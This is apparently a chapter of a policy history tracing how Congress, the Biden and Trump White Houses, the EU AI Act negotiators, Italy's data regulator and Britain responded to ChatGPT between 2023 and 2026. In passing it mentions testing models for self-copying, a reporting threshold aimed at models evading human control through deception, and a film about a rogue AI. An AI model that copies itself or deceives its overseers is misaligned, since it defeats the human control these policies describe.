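In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that combined the main ideas from their hearing. An independent body would license advanced models, as Altman had proposed, and people harmed by AI could sue, as Hawley wanted. The framework was an outline, and Congress did not enact it.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, preferred to consult first. According to Lenhart, he thought generative AI, which produces text or images, was so novel that it needed a more innovative process than public hearings. That autumn he held a series of closed-door forums with outside experts. The three in November covered elections, privacy, transparency and intellectual property, among other subjects, according to Tech Policy Press (2023). The public had to rely mostly on participants' own statements to learn what happened in the forums,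 whereas Altman's answers to Graham are available word for word.

Lenhart disputed the idea that Congress had to start from scratch, since dozens of relevant proposals were already before it. Representative Yvette Clarke had introduced a bill in 2019 to require labels on deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images of people. A 144-page privacy bill from 2022 would have made companies assess the effects of their algorithms. Lenhart argued that such proposals had trouble getting attention in 2023 because lawmakers were drawn to what was new. In *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (2023), she also noticed that people in Congress had begun to sort AI's dangers into near-term and existential risks.

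If she is right, the excitement over ChatGPT may have delayed rules that would have dealt with some of the harms senators complained about. Blackburn told the hearing that Congress still had no national privacy law. But ChatGPT can't be the only cause, since Lenhart already thought privacy and competition bills had a slim chance in the first days of January 2023, before most of the excitement began.

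Congress did produce more bills. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 88 AI-related federal bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, of which one passed. State legislatures considered more bills and passed more of them. Axios' *States fill the AI legislation void left by Congress* (2023) reported a count by BSA, a software industry alliance, of at least 191 bills in 31 states by late September, of which 14 became law.

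| Bills counted | 2022 | 2023 | Passed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, Stanford HAI | 88 | 181 | 1 |
| State, Stanford HAI | 61 | 150 | 38 |
| State, BSA in Axios, to September | Under 48 | 191 | 14 |

The two state counts must measure slightly different things, because Stanford found fewer proposals even though it covered the whole year, a longer period than BSA did. The longer period could explain why Stanford found more laws. By either count, states passed a far larger share of their bills than Congress did. Many of the state bills were narrow. Deepfakes were the most common subject in BSA's count, with 37 bills and six laws.

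Stanford HAI thinks the federal increase likely reflects growing public awareness of technologies such as ChatGPT. That is plausible, but the doubling probably overstates the effect, because a new Congress began in 2023. Unpassed bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and members reintroduce many of them in the next. Lenhart mentions several bills that returned this way, including the main competition bills.

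Some proposals also involved no regulation. Lieu, Eshoo and the Republican Ken Buck proposed a commission to study how the government might oversee AI, according to the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023). The annual defence act, which did become law, set up a competition for tools to detect and watermark AI-generated content. In January 2024 Lenhart found that requiring approval before release, the central idea of Altman's testimony, was missing from the discussion in Congress. She seems to have overlooked the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, although it was not a bill.

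### From licences to voluntary tests

Altman next testified to Congress in May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China. He stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American companies down, a message that Fortune (2025) contrasted with his appearance in 2023. The change may support those who had doubted his enthusiasm for regulation, although he had already told Senator Peter Welch in 2023 that an agency might slow American industry enough for China to pull ahead. He mentioned that risk as a caution in 2023 and made it central to his case in 2025, before a committee that was again friendly and shared his concern.

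Meanwhile, states kept passing AI laws. In *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn counted nearly 900 state bills on AI from 2019 to 2024, and 142 passed. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 in 2025, according to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank. That year California required developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York adopted a similar law. The two laws address some of the future dangers Altman had described to the Senate, but neither requires developers to have a licence. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that the laws' sponsors, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, had both announced campaigns for the US House.

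In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, according to Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. A White House policy framework of March 2026 also sought to override state rules, which for the most part only Congress can do. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* explains why a bargain would be hard to reach. Both parties accept exceptions for matters such as child safety, but Democrats would want more, and each addition would probably lose Republican votes.

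By June 2026 the federal approach to powerful new models was voluntary. Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release. Altman, who in 2023 had wanted an agency that could refuse a licence, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", according to the Miami Herald. On a visit to Washington he said the government should be able to test models with new levels of capability, but he did not commit to making such tests compulsory, as PYMNTS reported in *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*.

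Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Public opinion may push the new Congress to regulate AI. In 2026 CFR reported that 46% of voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively, and that people on both the left and the right were calling for regulation. But any general law would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

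## The White House: from an Oval Office trial to an executive order

In early April 2023, about six weeks before Altman testified to the Senate, President Joe Biden watched in the Oval Office as an aide asked ChatGPT to summarise the Supreme Court's ruling in *New Jersey v. Delaware*, a dispute over rights to the Delaware River, as a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden, a former senator for Delaware, had joked to Springsteen a few weeks earlier that the case gave his state a claim to the singer, who comes from New Jersey. Diamond reported for CNN that June, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, that ChatGPT wrote the lyrics immediately and the president was wowed. Less than seven months after the meeting, Biden signed a long executive order on AI.

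### Two accounts of the session

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, attended the meeting and described it a year later in an interview with *Wired*. According to Quartz, she and Biden asked ChatGPT about the lawsuit, had it explain the case to a first grader, and then asked for a legal brief, which it wrote as very formal analysis. *Biden used ChatGPT for the first time* (Varanasi, 2024), which drew on the same interview, also lists a song after the brief, which Quartz does not mention. Both say Biden also saw an AI-generated picture of his dog, Commander, in the Oval Office.

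CNN reported that an aide did the typing, while later reports suggest that Biden and Prabhakar used the program themselves. Both versions could be true if the aide typed what the others suggested. On 4 May an unnamed official told Reuters that Biden had experimented with ChatGPT, according to ThePrint, but the official may have meant the same session. There is little evidence that Biden ever typed a prompt himself. CNN's report is closer to the event. Prabhakar was a named participant, but she was recalling the story a year later, and it reflected well on her.

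The session gave Biden hands-on experience, but his staff arranged it and chose some of what he saw. According to a White House official cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), the president's April lesson in AI included deepfake videos of himself. But the main question came from his own joke, and he probably knew the case well enough to notice a bad summary. Prabhakar also had no product to sell, unlike Altman at the House dinner the following month.

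### From meetings to promises

That spring, senior officials met two or three times a week to work on AI policy, under the direction of the chief of staff's office. They began listing existing regulations that might apply to AI and looked for gaps that new ones would have to fill. Biden's closest advisers also began discussing AI regularly at their Saturday strategy sessions.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council attended, which shows how much policy attention AI now had. Biden dropped by and told the executives their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". According to the White House (2023), the discussion covered openness about AI systems, how to evaluate them and how to protect them from attack. The executives agreed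 more work was needed and promised to keep talking.

Seven companies made further promises on 21 July. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. The companies would put their models through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do something harmful. The tests would cover whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself. Altman had suggested the self-copying test to the Senate in May. The companies would also guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would publish reports on what each major new model could and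 could not do.

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and everything else already released. They therefore did not cover the version of ChatGPT that people were using that July. The companies also promised to develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, but not text. They would have needed to mark a picture of Commander from a sufficiently advanced new image generator, but not new Springsteen lyrics.

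Biden called the commitments real and concrete, but the document set no penalty for breaking them. An official had told Diamond that the government would use "appropriate methods" to make the companies keep them, but did not say what those methods were. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. Eight more companies joined in September. By then the administration was drafting an executive order, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as a bridge to government action.

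### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of it gives federal agencies tasks, with deadlines of between 90 days and a year (Boak and O'Brien, *Biden signing new AI order*, 2023).

The reporting duty went further because it applied to private companies. It was based on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large model with many uses that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons,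 automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Nobody can be sure whether an unfinished model will have such abilities, so the order used the amount of training computation as a temporary proxy. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

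Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The rule covered machines in a single data centre, joined by a fast network, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the main threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, and the biological threshold in under 17 minutes. Real training runs are slower, and at a third of full speed, reaching the main threshold would take about five weeks. The government would therefore know who owned the machines that could train a covered model within weeks.

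A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft, and the results of the model's red-team tests. It did not need permission to train or release anything. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the company had to report only the relevant tests it had run. GPT-4 was probably below the threshold, though OpenAI had not published the figure, so the requirement mainly applied to models that did not yet exist. The government had until 28 January 2024 to impose this requirement. The next day the White House convened its AI Council to review what agencies had done, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

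The order used the kind of threshold that Altman had described in May as the easiest, but it did not create the licence he had proposed, which would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress. It required the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly, as he had also advised.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the reporting duty went too far. In a committee letter (2024), he wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing or even considering an AI model, and that it protected established firms. In making the first charge, he ignored the threshold, which very few companies could afford to reach. The second charge is harder to judge, because a duty that applies only to the largest training runs falls mostly on established firms, but those firms can also best afford the paperwork.

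### What the order took from earlier work

Two documents had shaped the administration's approach before the April session. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, was a 73-page set of non-binding principles for protecting people from harm by automated systems. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, released the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It appeared two months after ChatGPT, too soon to have been a response to it. In February 2023 Biden also signed an order on racial equity that directed agencies to protect the public from discriminatory algorithms.

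These policies had little force. People who had advised the White House told Diamond that they valued the Blueprint but had worried that the administration was paying too little attention to AI. The problem predated Biden's presidency. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* reports that the White House budget office told agencies in 2020 to describe their legal powers to regulate AI, and that agencies other than the health department generally failed to comply.

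| Subject | Earlier work | What the 2023 order added |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The Blueprint and the February 2023 equity order | A commitment to build on both |
| Managing risk | NIST's voluntary framework | A companion guide for generative AI, and use of the framework in guidelines for critical infrastructure |
| AI-generated content | The companies' promises of July 2023 | Government guidance on labels and watermarks |
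| Foreign users of American cloud computing | Orders against malicious hackers | Proposed rules for reporting when foreigners train large models |
| The most powerful models | The companies' promises of July 2023 | Compulsory reports to the government |

The order also required officials to work NIST's voluntary framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, and then take steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. The budget office's guidance on agencies' own use of AI, which Diamond had called long-awaited in June, became final in March 2024. It set minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights and safety.

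The labelling rules are the part of the order most clearly connected to what Biden had seen. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard voice cloning, which needs only three seconds of a person's speech. Boak and O'Brien report that Biden made labels and watermarks a priority because of the possibility of false images and sounds. He also worried that scammers would phone older Americans in the voice of someone they loved.

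The reporting duty is harder to connect to the session, because a Springsteen song about a river gives no reason to think that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Private briefings on biological risk and outside experts may have had more influence. In his letter, which relies on reporting by Politico, Cruz alleges that staff of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, sent the White House substantial drafts and helped in particular with the section containing the duty. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is partisan, and in it Cruz also accuses the administration of using AI rules to control speech, but the spokesperson's description confirms that RAND had some part in the order.

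Biden also saw a fictional demonstration of AI at Camp David, where he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The film showed a machine escaping human control, which nothing in the April lesson could show. But it opened on 12 July, and according to Fortune (2023), the order was months in the making and the technology had alarmed Biden before he saw the film.

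### Why the White House sped up

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worked in the White House science office until the summer of 2022 and helped write the administration's principles for AI. He told Diamond that ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear". People who followed AI already knew about the dangers, he said, but the general public did not, and once it did, Congress and the White House stepped up their work on AI. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, also described a wake-up call inside the government.

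This fits the history of the Blueprint, in which the administration had written down many of its concerns in October 2022. By the following spring, it was giving them far more time. But Venkatasubramanian had left before ChatGPT came out, so he was judging the change from outside.

Other people familiar with the work credited Jeff Zients, who became chief of staff in February 2023 and knew the technology industry well. One senior official called him an "accelerator". Zients told Diamond that "you've got to measure time in weeks" when dealing with AI. He said the urgency also came from Biden, who had told him that the government could not move at its normal pace.

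Zients became chief of staff just as interest in ChatGPT was growing rapidly, so the timing of events inside the White House cannot separate his influence from ChatGPT's. A comparison with Congress partly separates them, because Congress took up AI in the same months and Zients did not run it. His arrival therefore cannot be the main reason AI became urgent in Washington, but it may well help explain why the White House produced an order in seven months while Congress was still holding hearings.

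When ChatGPT was released, the White House already had a policy to build on. It also had a reason to act quickly, because Biden thought the government had responded too late to the risks of social media, and his officials were determined not to repeat the mistake. Barack Obama, whose administration had published a report on AI in 2016, also helped with the order. According to Landers and Barr, he met industry leaders to press them on national security and discrimination, and he discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June.

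### Whether the session changed Biden's mind

The *TIME* profile *Arati Prabhakar* suggests that the executive order might not have happened without Prabhakar, who had demonstrated ChatGPT to Biden six months earlier. Varanasi reports that after the demonstration, Biden asked his team to address the risks of AI, and that this request led to the order.

Diamond's earlier report, however, says that Biden ended the April meeting by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority, and that this had been clear inside the West Wing for weeks. Prabhakar's account does not really contradict this. She said that Biden knew about the technology beforehand and that the demonstrations "gave him direct experience" of it. His reaction, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that", shows surprise at what the program could do, which is different from deciding for the first time that AI mattered.

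The session most likely confirmed a priority that Biden's staff already held, and it probably made him support it more energetically. According to the *TIME* profile, he went straight from the song to asking how people would use the technology. In the following months he discussed AI at two Cabinet meetings and two meetings of his science council. In June he told civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed, and in October he let a 30-minute review of the order run to 70 minutes. By then he had also heard from company heads, academics and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, so the session doesn't fully explain his support. A record of what Biden thought about AI in March would help to settle how much the session influenced him. The February equity order shows that his administration cared about biased algorithms, but it is little evidence of his own views.

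### The revocation and what survived it

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The order had lasted less than 15 months. In April 2024, a RAND paper quoted in Cruz's letter had warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider a more permanent measure, but Congress had not passed one.

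Revoking an order does not automatically undo work that agencies have already finished. Later that January, a second White House order required officials to review all the policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's. The new administration also quickly pushed out most of the more than 200 AI experts the Biden administration had recruited in its final 18 months, according to a *TIME* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025). Their work had included shortening Social Security waiting times and simplifying tax filing.

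The revocation did not cancel NIST's framework, which predated the order, or the promises of July 2023, which the companies had made separately. The companies had said they intended to keep those promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No comprehensive federal law on AI has followed, so the promises still stand by their own terms, though the government has no more power to enforce them than it had in 2023.

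The computation threshold has outlasted the order that introduced it. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 10²⁶ operations to define which models it covers. Unlike the promises of July 2023, the law carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *AI Challenges and Opportunities in the Legal Space*. The federal order that Trump signed in June 2026 only invites companies to submit their models for testing.

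## The European Union: a law already in draft is rewritten

The European Union requires the makers of the most capable AI models to test them, whereas testing is voluntary under the American order of June 2026. The EU could go further partly because it already had a law in draft. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had published the draft AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's launch.

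A Commission proposal goes to the Council, where ministers represent the member states, and to the elected European Parliament. Each adopts its own version, and negotiators then try to agree on a single text in three-way talks called trilogues. ChatGPT was released in the middle of this process. Several of the drafts are public, so anyone can check what legislators had planned for such programs before one became popular.

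### A law about uses

The Commission sorted AI by use. It wanted to ban a few uses, put strict conditions on "high-risk" ones, require disclosure for others, such as deepfakes, and leave the rest alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters and software that scores exams as high-risk. Officials had decided in 2020 that AI was neither good nor bad in itself and that the law should deal with how people used it, the Deccan Herald reported in December 2023.

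A system's risk level depended on its "intended purpose". MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023) quotes the definition, which covers whatever use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works well for a program built to sort CVs, because the seller knows that employers will use it for hiring and can check whether it marks down women or older applicants before selling it.

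Suppose a recruitment agency builds a CV sorter that sends each CV to GPT-3 and asks for a score out of ten. OpenAI never described GPT-3 as a hiring tool, and the model can also write recipes or correct a student's grammar. Under the proposal, all the high-risk duties would have fallen on the agency and none on OpenAI, including duties about training data the agency had never seen and a model it could not inspect.

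Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that GPT-3 came out in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its proposal. They attribute the proposal's approach to path dependence. The Commission kept to the approach it had set out in a white paper in February 2020, when public debate about AI was mostly about statistical software for tasks such as predicting reoffending.

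Some people objected early. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who advised the Commission, says he sent back 20 pages of comments on a draft. He complained that anything missing from the list of high-risk uses would not count. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, told a public consultation that the proposal did not deal with general-purpose AI, according to Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). Risto Uuk is the institute's head of European policy, so he has an interest in crediting it with foresight, but the Council took up the same problem within months.

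### Three presidencies, three answers

A different country chairs the Council's work every six months. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic each redrafted the rules on general-purpose AI before the Council settled its position.

Slovenia's draft, published as the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), exempted general-purpose systems. Under its new Article 52a, such a system had no intended purpose, and selling or using one did not by itself trigger any requirement. The explanation accompanying the draft gave question answering and translation as examples of what these systems do, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Anyone who built such a system into a product for a regulated use became the legal provider of that product. The recruitment agency would therefore still have been responsible for OpenAI's model, but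 now under an explicit rule.

France reversed this in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) deleted the Slovenian article and put duties on the makers of any general-purpose system that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose. These makers would have had to manage the system's risks, meet requirements on training data, accuracy and security, keep technical documentation for ten years, and help the companies that built on their systems. The duties covered open-source systems but exempted small and medium-sized companies.

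The French draft also exempted a maker from all of these duties if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the maker had sufficient reason to think people would misuse the system anyway. OpenAI could have prohibited uses such as hiring in its terms and then disputed for years whether it had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

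Under the Czech presidency's version, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would decide later how to apply them through an implementing act, a binding rule that it makes under an existing law, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. Ministers adopted this version on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, 2022).

That was six days after ChatGPT's release, but the Council's provisions on general-purpose AI were older. Open Future, a digital policy group that followed the negotiations, noted that they had not changed since a Czech draft of late September. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, accused the Council of putting the issue off.

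### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament had not yet agreed on its version, so it had the most freedom to react. According to Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, two German members gave speeches that ChatGPT had drafted, much as Auchincloss had done in Washington.

Others thought the excitement was a poor guide to lawmaking. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for industry, told a parliamentary hearing on 2 March 2023, "We're not going to regulate this, because it's a specific application." He said there would be a different application tomorrow, and that existing law already dealt with how companies obtained their data. A few days later, Russell warned against adapting legislation to the latest fad. This was consistent with his earlier objection to the omission of most AI systems, rather than of one product.

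By then Parliament's negotiators were already discussing duties for every maker of a general-purpose system, regardless of how people used it. On 14 June Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Inside Privacy reported that the text now included rules for "foundation models", defined as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

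These rules applied to the companies that made the models, not to their users (Sidley, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, 2023). Parliament wanted makers to identify risks early, test their models more and document them better, whatever the final application (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024). OpenAI would have had these duties even if no recruiter used its model.

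Under Parliament's text, makers of generative models also had to meet transparency requirements, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). These extra duties are probably ChatGPT's clearest effect on the text. The Council's drafters had mostly thought of general-purpose AI as a component that other companies would build into riskier products. Parliament was now also regulating a chatbot that wrote text for the public and had been trained on other people's writing.

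### The dispute of November 2023

France, Germany and Italy had come out against strict rules for these models by October. In November they agreed to support "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*. Developers would have to publish information about their safety tests but would face no penalty, at least at first, for withholding it. The three governments argued that the law should regulate applications of the technology rather than the technology itself, which had been the Commission's view in 2021. France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. One member of Parliament told Politico that the three countries' agreement was "a declaration of war". Together they could block the law in the Council.

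On 28 November, Spain, which then held the presidency, circulated a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that can competently do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Every maker of such models would have some duties, and makers of models with "systemic risk", which might seriously harm public health, security or society as a whole, would have more. Companies could show that they complied by following an approved code of practice, which partly met what the three governments wanted.

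The Spanish draft presumed that a model had the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure Biden had used in his executive order four weeks earlier. When the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks, the figure was 10²⁵. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) gives this as a number of operations per second, but it is the total for all of training. Experts thought GPT-4 was the only model at the time that would automatically exceed it. The original figure would probably have excluded GPT-4, as Biden's order probably did.

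| | French draft, May 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Makers of systems with possible high-risk uses | Makers of all foundation models | Makers of all general-purpose models |
| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an exception for open-source models |
| Public summary of training material | No | Copyrighted material, for generative models | Yes |
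| Extra duties for the most capable models | No | No | Yes, including adversarial tests and incident reports |

The open-source exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Parliament approved the final law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the EU published it that July.

### Did ChatGPT break the plan?

In early 2023, Politico described European rulemakers as starting over. That description is fair if it refers to the Commission's proposal, which did not address general-purpose AI at all. But the Council had been working on the problem for a year before ChatGPT's launch, and the French definition of May 2022 would clearly have covered it. MLex made a similar objection within weeks. The Deccan Herald reported that ChatGPT "blindsided" policymakers, but also that Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, had argued before the release that the law must cover such models.

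Uuk argues that the gap was already visible and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". The dates support him. However, he describes a fairly steady process of adaptation, and the drafts are less orderly than that. He credits Slovenia with first hinting that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but Slovenia proposed an exemption. France then wrote detailed duties, which the Czech presidency put off. When ChatGPT came out, the Council was moving towards less specific rules.

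Without the launch, the EU would probably still have passed some rules on general-purpose AI, perhaps close to the Czech version, with the Commission specifying the duties years later. Parliament would have asked for more, but from governments that resisted strict rules even in late 2023, when the public was paying far more attention. ChatGPT's main effect was probably to put duties for model makers into the law itself.

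Gabriele Mazzini, the principal drafter of the Commission's proposal, thinks this made the law worse. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* summarises an interview he gave to the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025. Mazzini said ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged apocalyptic scenarios. The terms of the Commission and Parliament were due to end in 2024, and everyone wanted to show voters a finished law. Legislators therefore added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly complete text instead of starting a separate, more careful process. They also left the risk categories unchanged, although the Commission had designed them for a world without generative AI.

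There is good evidence that negotiators rushed the part of the law that covers the most powerful models. On 28 November, the Spanish presidency asked governments whether they would accept the new system of thresholds and a new enforcement body, the AI Office. Negotiators closed the deal ten days later, after changing the main threshold by a factor of ten.

Haste did not necessarily cause most of the Act's problems. Silicon Continent, though hostile to the law, notes that the high-risk categories and the many layers of national and European authorities came before the rush. Mazzini is also defending his own work, since the late section was needed partly because his draft had left out general-purpose AI. His objection goes beyond timing, because he now doubts whether the EU should regulate AI technology at all and would have preferred to close specific legal gaps. A separate law might have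 been better written, but the US Congress took the slower route in 2023 and has still not passed a general AI law.

The late changes improved the law at least on the recruitment agency's problem. Model makers must now give companies that build on their models the information those companies need, which the 2021 proposal did not require.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Breton's claim that existing law could deal with ChatGPT was tested within a month. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, urgently ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an existing EU privacy law separate from the AI Act. The Associated Press (2023) quoted the authority as saying the restriction would last "until ChatGPT respects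 privacy". OpenAI then blocked access for users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

In April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month, according to its notice *ChatGPT*. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced an age check, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again before the deadline.

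The Garante made a binding decision about ChatGPT four months after the launch, before Parliament voted or Altman testified to the Senate. It objected to how OpenAI collected and protected personal information, not to what the program could do. It could have raised much the same objections to a far less impressive product, though perhaps less quickly.

The authority's final decision fared badly. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine after finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had failed to report the breach properly. OpenAI appealed and told the judges what its executives had told the press, that ChatGPT was a research preview that had become unexpectedly popular, according to the judgment of the Court of Rome (2026).

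A company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the data regulator of the country where it is based. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it in February 2024. In March 2026, the court hearing the appeal ruled that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish regulator at that point, and it annulled the fine. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026), so the Irish regulator can still take up the allegations.

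The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* disputes the court's reasoning and argues that there is a gap in enforcement for the months around the launch. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations in 2023. None had issued a final decision on the launch period by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Existing law therefore quickly changed the product but has not yet settled whether OpenAI was allowed to build it as it did.

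### The rules in 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Makers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Makers of open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the model has systemic risk. Makers of models with systemic risk must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

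The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Most companies rely on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they follow the rules. Uuk reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signing does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that official technical standards would provide, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had not asked for such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

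The older part of the Act has been delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for listed uses, such as hiring and education, by 16 months to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies would need. By October they had published only one standard. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

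Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, and a delay leaves most of them in place.

The delay also complicates Mazzini's account. The section that legislators added in a hurry is in force, although the Commission has been able to punish violations for only four months. The high-risk rules come from his own draft, and the EU has had since 2021 to prepare for them. The recruitment agency's CV sorter, the kind of product the Commission had in mind from the start, does not have to comply with them until December 2027.

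## Britain, the Bletchley summit and the idea of an international agency

Having left the European Union in 2020, Britain could write its own rules for AI. In March 2023 its government planned to write as few as possible. By November it still had no AI law, but it had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and was paying researchers to find out whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon.

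### From adoption to safety

The UK government published a white paper setting out its plans four months after ChatGPT's launch. Existing regulators would apply general principles in their own fields. The government warned that "a heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation" and chose to focus on how people used AI rather than on particular technologies. The European Commission had started from much the same idea in 2021, but by March 2023 the European Parliament was moving away from it. British ministers approved the white paper after months of headlines about ChatGPT, so the headlines alone had not convinced them that they needed a law.

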